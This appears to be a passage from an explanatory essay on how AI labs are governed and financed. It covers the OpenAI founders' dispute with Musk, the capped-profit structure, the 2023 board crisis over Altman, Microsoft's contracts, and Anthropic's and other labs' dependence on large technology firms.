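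Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. They could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and the for-profit plan lapsed. The exchange also showed that, although nobody owned OpenAI, a donor who provided a large part of its money could put pressure on it by threatening to stop.

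### The argument over motives

Musk's lawyers told the jury that Altman and Brockman abandoned a charity's mission to enrich themselves. The "Honest Thoughts" email partly supports this claim. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from challenging Musk over control earlier. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so badly, and were unsure whether AGI was truly his main motivation. But Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI.

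OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Musk as someone who wanted power and later became a competitor. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, KIOS reported. According to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, Brockman testified that Musk had disliked not having control at Zip2, his earlier company. Brockman also said Musk had linked his wish to control OpenAI to an $80 billion plan for a city on Mars. Brockman denied ever making Musk a commitment about OpenAI's corporate structure.

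Musk replied that he could accept a for-profit arm to fund the charity, provided "the tail didn't wag the dog". His lawyers quoted Brockman's private journal to show that Musk had wanted OpenAI to stay essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes the quotation and gives a longer extract in which Musk discusses a move to a "B-corp" or "C-corp", both for-profit forms.

The emails show that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted a for-profit company in the summer of 2017 and fell out over who would control it. We cannot tell from the emails whether Musk sought control mainly to keep AI safe or for his own ends, or how far money influenced the others. Each of them may have had several motives at once, and Brockman and Sutskever more or less admitted that they did.

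### The Tesla proposal

The founders still needed money. In January 2018 they considered selling a cryptocurrency, but members of OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk said it would destroy the lab's credibility. He then wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and forwarded a proposal by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher working on Tesla's self-driving software.

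Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses at around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and thought they might since have doubled. Google could easily afford that but OpenAI could not, and if OpenAI kept publishing research without being able to compete, it would be helping Google for free. Karpathy was not keen on turning OpenAI into an ordinary company, because building a product would distract from research and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He suggested attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the work. Musk agreed that only Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of matching Google, though he thought even that chance was small.

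By OpenAI's account, the offer would have given the lab an immediate budget of $1 billion, about twice Karpathy's estimate of DeepMind's spending, and that budget would have risen exponentially. But OpenAI would have become part of Tesla, a carmaker run by Musk. Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out in September, when discussing the purchase of a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. A merger would have put the lab under both Tesla and Musk, whose control they had just refused, with no more protection than DeepMind had at Google.

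OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk thus agreed that donations were not enough, whatever he later thought of the remedy.

### The Charter

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI promises not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power" and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also says it expects to need substantial resources, and Altman had already begun looking for investors when the Charter was published.

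The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The reasoning is that two labs in a close race may both skip safety tests, and that the risk falls if one of them drops out. Brockman had made the point more bluntly in January, saying that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

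OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. If DeepMind had reached a 60% chance in 2018 of building AGI within two years, OpenAI's leaders could have disputed the estimate, or accepted it but judged that DeepMind was not value-aligned. They very likely would have judged it that way, given what they had written about Hassabis a few months earlier. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that it could not otherwise influence how AGI affects society. This commitment gives its leaders a standing reason to keep competing.

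The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat its promise to stop competing. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could include a pause, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead.

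### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI created a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners provide money or work in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit kept the control rights by becoming the general partner, while investors and employees received economic rights as limited partners.

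*OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) describes an arrangement in which the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and everyone who joined signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. The board then had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes, leaving at least five to vote on such questions. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the company, were all on the board, although in 2015 Altman had thought that the head of the research team should probably stay off it.

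Directors without a financial stake in the company first decided whether paying anything out was consistent with its mission. Investors and employees then received their shares, up to a cap that each had negotiated in advance, and the nonprofit received everything above the caps. OpenAI did not publish the order in which the limited partners were paid.

For investors in the first round, the cap was 100 times the money they put in. A stake of $10 million could therefore return at most $1 billion:

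| What the stake would earn without a cap | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

If the $10 million had bought 1% of the profits, and later investors had not diluted that share, the company would have had to pay out $100 billion in total before the investor reached the cap. Until then, the nonprofit would have received nothing from that stake.

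The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Later accounts that also put Microsoft's cap at 100 times its investment may therefore be wrong.

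### Was it a good bargain?

The case for taking investors was mainly about computing costs. Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (Vanian, 2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion a year that United Way, a very large American charity, was raising at the time. OpenAI had collected about $135 million in donations in total. It also needed something like startup equity to keep its staff, because Brockman had reported in 2018 that people were leaving almost entirely over pay.

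The founders never fully tested how much donors would give, but nothing in their emails suggests that any donor would have given billions. A stronger reply to Altman is that OpenAI did not have to build the largest models and could have remained a smaller lab that worked on safety and published its findings. The founders rejected this because they thought a lab behind the frontier would have no say in how others used AGI. The case for taking investors is much weaker for anyone who doubts this.

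OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argued that the cap made the company safer, because limiting returns removed the incentive to capture value without bound and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But the cap removes that incentive only for investors who are close to it. Suppose that skipping six months of tests would raise the value of a first-round stake of $10 million from $200 million to $300 million. The investor, being below the cap, would gain the full $100 million, as in an ordinary company. The nonprofit's board could still insist on the tests, and Altman told Musk in 2022 that it could even cancel all equity if safety required it. But the board would be acting against the financial interests of the company's investors and much of its staff.

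Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) mocked the assurance that only some directors could have a financial interest. Employees' financial interests were perhaps a greater concern. Before 2019, a researcher who thought OpenAI should slow down had a salary to lose. Afterwards, many also held a stake that would grow in value with the company, and the board could not run the lab without them. Brockman and Sutskever had already described in 2017 how the prospect of equity had kept them from raising a concern about control.

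Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* what would stop OpenAI from becoming more like an ordinary for-profit company, or from raising the cap on investors' returns from 100 times their investment to 1,000 times. The 2019 announcement offered little protection, since OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure as the world changed. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise over time. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure without caps. OpenAI restructured a year later.

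## Why was the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive reversed in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Investors had no vote on either decision, so the episode is a clear test of whether a nonprofit can keep its formal control when the company's staff and investors oppose it.

### The board and its powers

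The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, according to the company's announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

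The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company, so its board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The directors owed no fiduciary duty to Microsoft or other investors, although the company still had to honour its contracts with them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job, and that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

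OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three independents were four of the six directors. Earlier in 2023, before Reid Hoffman and two others left, the board had nine members and the same four would have been one vote short. In testimony given under oath in October 2025 and posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until the majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

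### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday the board told Altman of its decision a few minutes before it took effect. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and he came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. That night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

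By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too, after apologizing publicly for his part in the dismissal. But the other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, still had a majority on the board, and a person close to the negotiations said the board was prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit.

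On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Investors had reportedly put Taylor on a list of possible directors over the weekend. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

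### How people without votes put pressure on the board

The investors had a weak legal position because they could not vote on the nonprofit's directors and had agreed to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns. The Irish Times reported that some venture capitalists were exploring legal action, but the board agreed to reinstate the chief executive before any court could rule.

Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Within 24 hours it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them, according to The American Bazaar's report of testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella also acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That is more than twice the $13 billion Microsoft had pledged to invest in OpenAI.

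Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the previous leadership, but Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He may not have needed to, because Microsoft's job offer gave employees a credible alternative and Microsoft stood to benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft. Courthouse News reported that Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

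The staff letter demanded that the remaining directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and warned that the signatories might otherwise move to Microsoft. The signatories also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee.

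We can't know how many of the 747 employees who signed the letter would have resigned. Signing is easier than resigning, especially once most of one's colleagues have signed. But the threat mattered even if many would have stayed, because losing even half of them, including most of the senior researchers, could have crippled the company.

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so staff could generally sell them only when the company arranged a sale. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead such a sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reported that the sale had been due to close as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. Thrive was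 also among the investors trying to bring Altman back.

Suppose an engineer held shares worth $2 million at that valuation and planned to sell half of them. If the sale collapsed, she would miss out on $1 million in cash, and her remaining shares would be worth much less if her colleagues left. Restoring Altman was the surest way to protect both the sale and the value of her remaining shares. If Microsoft compensated her for the shares, she could also threaten to leave without risking much.

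OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for computing power. Nadella testified that Microsoft had charged OpenAI reduced prices in its early years, as reported in Quartz (2026). By 2023 OpenAI could not train large models or run ChatGPT without Microsoft's data centres. No public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to cut off that supply, and Nadella testified that he had tried to reassure customers that services would continue. But to rebuild OpenAI, the board would have needed new researchers and continued access to Microsoft's computers, while Microsoft was hiring OpenAI's existing researchers.

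### Legal control of an empty company

The nonprofit had legal control of OpenAI, but employees could leave. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so the board could not simply forbid them to join Microsoft.

If 700 of the 770 employees had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI's name, models and contracts, and its board could still have refused to release a new model. But it would have had few people to run the existing models or build better ones. The departing staff would have gone on building AI at Microsoft, which already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit's directors had no vote at Microsoft, whose directors served its stockholders.

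Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The executives similarly told the board that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in more direct words than his own, that it would be consistent.

Her answer has some logic, because closing a dangerous lab could serve the mission of a nonprofit dedicated to safe AI. But closing OpenAI would have done little for safety if the same people had carried on at Microsoft under weaker oversight. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

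Some employees signed the letter for a similar reason. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms. So the 747 signatures can't all be taken as support for Altman.

### The approach to Anthropic

The directors also briefly considered keeping OpenAI running by merging it with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they discussed the merger on Saturday or Sunday, and that Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or it had approached her.

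The board then held a call with several people from Anthropic, including co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. The Anthropic group expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors being much more supportive, Toner most of all, though this is one participant's recollection almost two years later. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that the talks took place, 97.9 WEVE reported.

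A merger with Anthropic would have given the board experienced leaders and a second group of researchers, making the threat of a walkout less serious. It would also have combined two of the few frontier labs under one management. Many OpenAI employees might have left anyway, since they were demanding Altman's return and Anthropic was a competitor.

### The disputed reasons for the dismissal

In a short public explanation, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but it gave no example.

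In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust. It did not result from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work on AI, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The review also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

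OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too removed from the review to judge its integrity. But the summary supports the old board on its legal authority and the accuracy of its statement. Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

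Former directors have since given more detail. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" in a deposition that the jury heard in 2026. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and worried about his resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff.

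Sutskever had put many of these complaints into a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that he disagreed with former colleagues who had accused him of misleading them, The Mendocino Voice reported.

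One disputed incident concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about the matter. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

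This incident helps explain how the board could have had a problem with safety oversight even if it did not dismiss Altman over a particular danger. The directors relied on him to tell them which models had passed which checks. If they could not trust his answers, they could not know when to intervene.

The trial did not settle any of this. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on his allegation that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

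### Did the structure fail?

The simplest argument that the governance structure failed is that the board used its most important power, dismissing the chief executive, and could not make the decision last. McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Yet within four days the investors had the chief executive they wanted, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) concluded in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the episode showed such oversight mechanisms may be weaker than they look.

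The legal part of the structure worked. Nobody outside the board could cancel the dismissal or remove a director, whereas in an ordinary company, investors with a majority of the votes could have replaced the directors. The three remaining independent directors could have kept Shear in charge on Tuesday, but they chose to settle.

But the structure protected only the directors' voting power. They had no reserve of staff, money or computing power, and depended on people who could withdraw all three. That was a serious flaw in a company meant to put its mission before its investors, because the board could overrule the investors only while the staff were willing to stay.

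### Did the board mishandle the dismissal?

There is strong evidence that the board rushed the dismissal. WilmerHale found that it acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, fully investigate the complaints or let Altman answer them. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied heavily on Murati's account and had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them, he said it had not occurred to him.

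The board also seems to have misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors gave them a one-sentence accusation against a leader they knew, while McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the board and called its handling "amateur city". He had his own reasons to criticize the board, but it had told employees hardly more than it told him.

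The board had some reason for secrecy. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Warning Microsoft might also have given Altman's supporters time to organize. Still, the board could have discreetly checked the main allegations, prepared a fuller explanation for the day of the dismissal, and made sure that Murati and other senior executives would support the decision. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on its side, though they would still have had financial reasons for wanting Altman back.

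### Could any structure have held against staff with unsold shares?

The share sale gave a large part of the workforce the same reason to want a quick return to normal. An employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares would find it much harder to risk the company for its mission than an independent director with no equity would. $29 billion from Microsoft, about a third of OpenAI's valuation, might have covered much of what the staff stood to lose by leaving.

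This is good evidence that money strengthened the revolt, but it does not show how much. Campbell gave a different reason for signing. Sutskever, who also owned a stake, testified that he had not worried about losing it, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board could have produced a large revolt even without the sale.

The board's decision was also unusually severe, because it removed the company's leader without telling employees why. If the board had instead delayed one model for six months and published a safety reason, the decision would have threatened employees' shares less and given them less reason to leave. So the episode does not prove that employees with equity would defeat every safety decision.

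Employee shares were also part of OpenAI's structure. The company had given employees economic rights in 2019 to compete for talent. It could have arranged smaller, more regular sales so that less of their wealth depended on a single deal. The board might also have waited for the pending sale to close, which it did in February 2024 at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Many employees would then have had cash and less to fear from a crisis. But new directors might have filled the empty seats by then, and the four votes against Altman might no longer have been a majority.

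## Can a large technology firm control a lab without buying it?

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman as CEO. Large firms can also influence a lab by signing contracts that limit what it does with its technology, or by supplying its computers while holding a minority of its shares. They can also hire the lab's leaders and license the technology those people built without buying the company, although some firms do buy it.

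### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, came with a commercial agreement. OpenAI did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. It also made Microsoft's Azure its exclusive cloud provider.

Under an unusual clause in the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI alone could declare that it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so too early. On paper, a board that did not trust Microsoft with a very powerful model could have declared AGI and kept the model to itself.

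In practice the board may have had much less freedom. In December 2024 The Information, quoted by Willison, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the report is right, the board could not have used the clause to cut Microsoft off before then.

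The two companies rewrote the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use. A declaration would also have had less effect than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue (reportedly about 20%) and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030.

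Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It could use OpenAI's technology to do so, subject to limits on computing power that were far above what the leading models of the time needed. OpenAI's technology could therefore help a large company try to build AGI alone, which OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent.

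Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another amendment to their agreement. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

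Willison took those last words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agreed. The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel, so it is unclear whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a revised partnership in July, but the main change it reported, the loss of exclusivity, was already in April's agreement.

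The published terms of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI mostly concern where OpenAI can sell its products, who supplies its computers and who gets the revenue. None of them lets Microsoft order OpenAI to release a model or skip a test. They still affected what OpenAI could do. In 2025 OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Windsurf did not want Microsoft to get access to its technology through the contract.

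Microsoft's licence also creates a more direct safety problem. It covers the weights of OpenAI's models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the code that runs them, so Microsoft can offer the models through its own products. If OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT because of a dangerous flaw, Microsoft might still be able to run its copy. It is unclear from the published summaries whether OpenAI could make Microsoft stop.

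The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. Microsoft first disputed the report and later confirmed it. The board could review a release, but Microsoft had the model and could use it without waiting for the board's approval.

### Anthropic's suppliers and their shares

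Anthropic's large technology partners own shares without ordinary votes. After the November 2026 listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Amazon has no board seat and cannot send an observer to meetings.

Contracts also limit how much of Anthropic the two firms can own. Fortune (2026) put Google's limit at 15%, and NDTV Profit put Amazon's at 12%. Amazon's 14.6% stake appears to exceed its limit, but the limit may count shares differently. Before the listing, Bloomberg calculated Amazon's stake at about 9%, counting stock that Anthropic might still have to issue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

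The supply contracts give these firms more leverage than the shares do. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. If Anthropic has used less than $110 billion of Amazon's services when that contract ends in 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

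AI labs often agree to buy from the firms that invest in them. When Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia To Invest Up To $15 Billion In Anthropic*. Microsoft's share of the investment was up to $5 billion, a sixth of what Anthropic promised to spend on Azure.

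Some suppliers also finance Anthropic, with conditions attached. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) in place of rent. The interest rate is 9% a year, rising to 13% during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $10 billion note would grow to about $10.9 billion after a year at the normal rate, or $11.4 billion at the higher one.

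Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Google pledged up to $40 billion in April 2026, and Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of this depend on revenue targets. Google's condition matters more for safety, because holding back a model for six months could cost Anthropic both the model's sales in that period and some of the financing. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how likely it is to miss one.

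The $26 billion of stock that technology companies bought alongside the listing reduced this pressure. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion and four others the rest, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*. Zinner explains that Google's purchase counted towards financing it had already promised. Before the sale, Anthropic could still seek $20 billion from Google if it met the conditions; afterwards it had $10 billion in cash and could seek only $10 billion more. AMD's purchase worked in the same way. Together the two firms turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash, which left them with less money to withhold, although they own more of the company than before.

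Anthropic also depends on these firms to reach customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came this way, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned in its filing that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reported. A cloud company could punish Anthropic without a board seat by promoting a competing model to the same customers, if its contract allowed this.

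Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it can move some work between them. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $84.5 billion, but it can cancel most of the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Its obligations to Google and Amazon are much harder to leave, and other suppliers may have little spare capacity when Anthropic needs it. For example, some of the capacity that Anthropic ordered from Google and Broadcom in April would not start to arrive until 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

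### Hiring the people and licensing the technology

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation and made a chatbot called Pi. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft.

In March 2024, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, where Suleyman became head of a new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed them. Reuters reported at the time that Microsoft had agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. According to press accounts, about $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and $30 million was for its agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, who reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. It then appointed a new chief executive, Sean White,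 and turned to selling AI software to businesses.

After the deal, Inflection still existed and owned its models. It also remained a public benefit corporation, because hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology do not amend its charter. But most of the people who had built its AI had gone to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, so Inflection's directors no longer oversaw them.

Inflection's stockholders would normally have had to vote on a takeover or a sale of nearly all its assets. A non-exclusive licence generally does not need a vote, because the company keeps the technology and can license it to others. The stockholders also had little reason to object once they were getting their money back. A trust that elected the board could have pressed the directors to refuse the licence, but Microsoft might still have hired the team, as it had offered to do with OpenAI's staff.

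Other companies soon made similar deals. The amounts below come from press reports:

| Deal | Amount | Who left | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | A chatbot company under new leadership |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers | A business that Cognition, another startup, bought within days |
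| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder and other leaders of the chip designer | A separate company with a cloud service |

A lab can refuse an acquisition offer and still lose a founder to the company that made it. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Meta offered to buy the lab in 2025, when it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he said no, while Gross "in some sense said yes" by joining Meta.

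Sutskever also said that Gross was the only person to leave the company. If so, the company fared much better than Inflection, because it kept its research team and Sutskever took over as chief executive. He had reason to present the outcome as a success, but his account suggests that a lab's protection against this kind of deal comes mostly from its staff wanting to stay.

### Buying the whole company

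SpaceX and xAI, both led by Elon Musk, merged in February 2026 to form a company valued at $1.25 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). xAI had started as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI therefore gave up that protection while it was still independent, before the merger.

SpaceX later bought Cursor, a coding tool that let programmers choose among models from several labs. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. A buyer may promise to let an acquired company keep working with everyone, but the buyer's competitors can refuse to work with that company.

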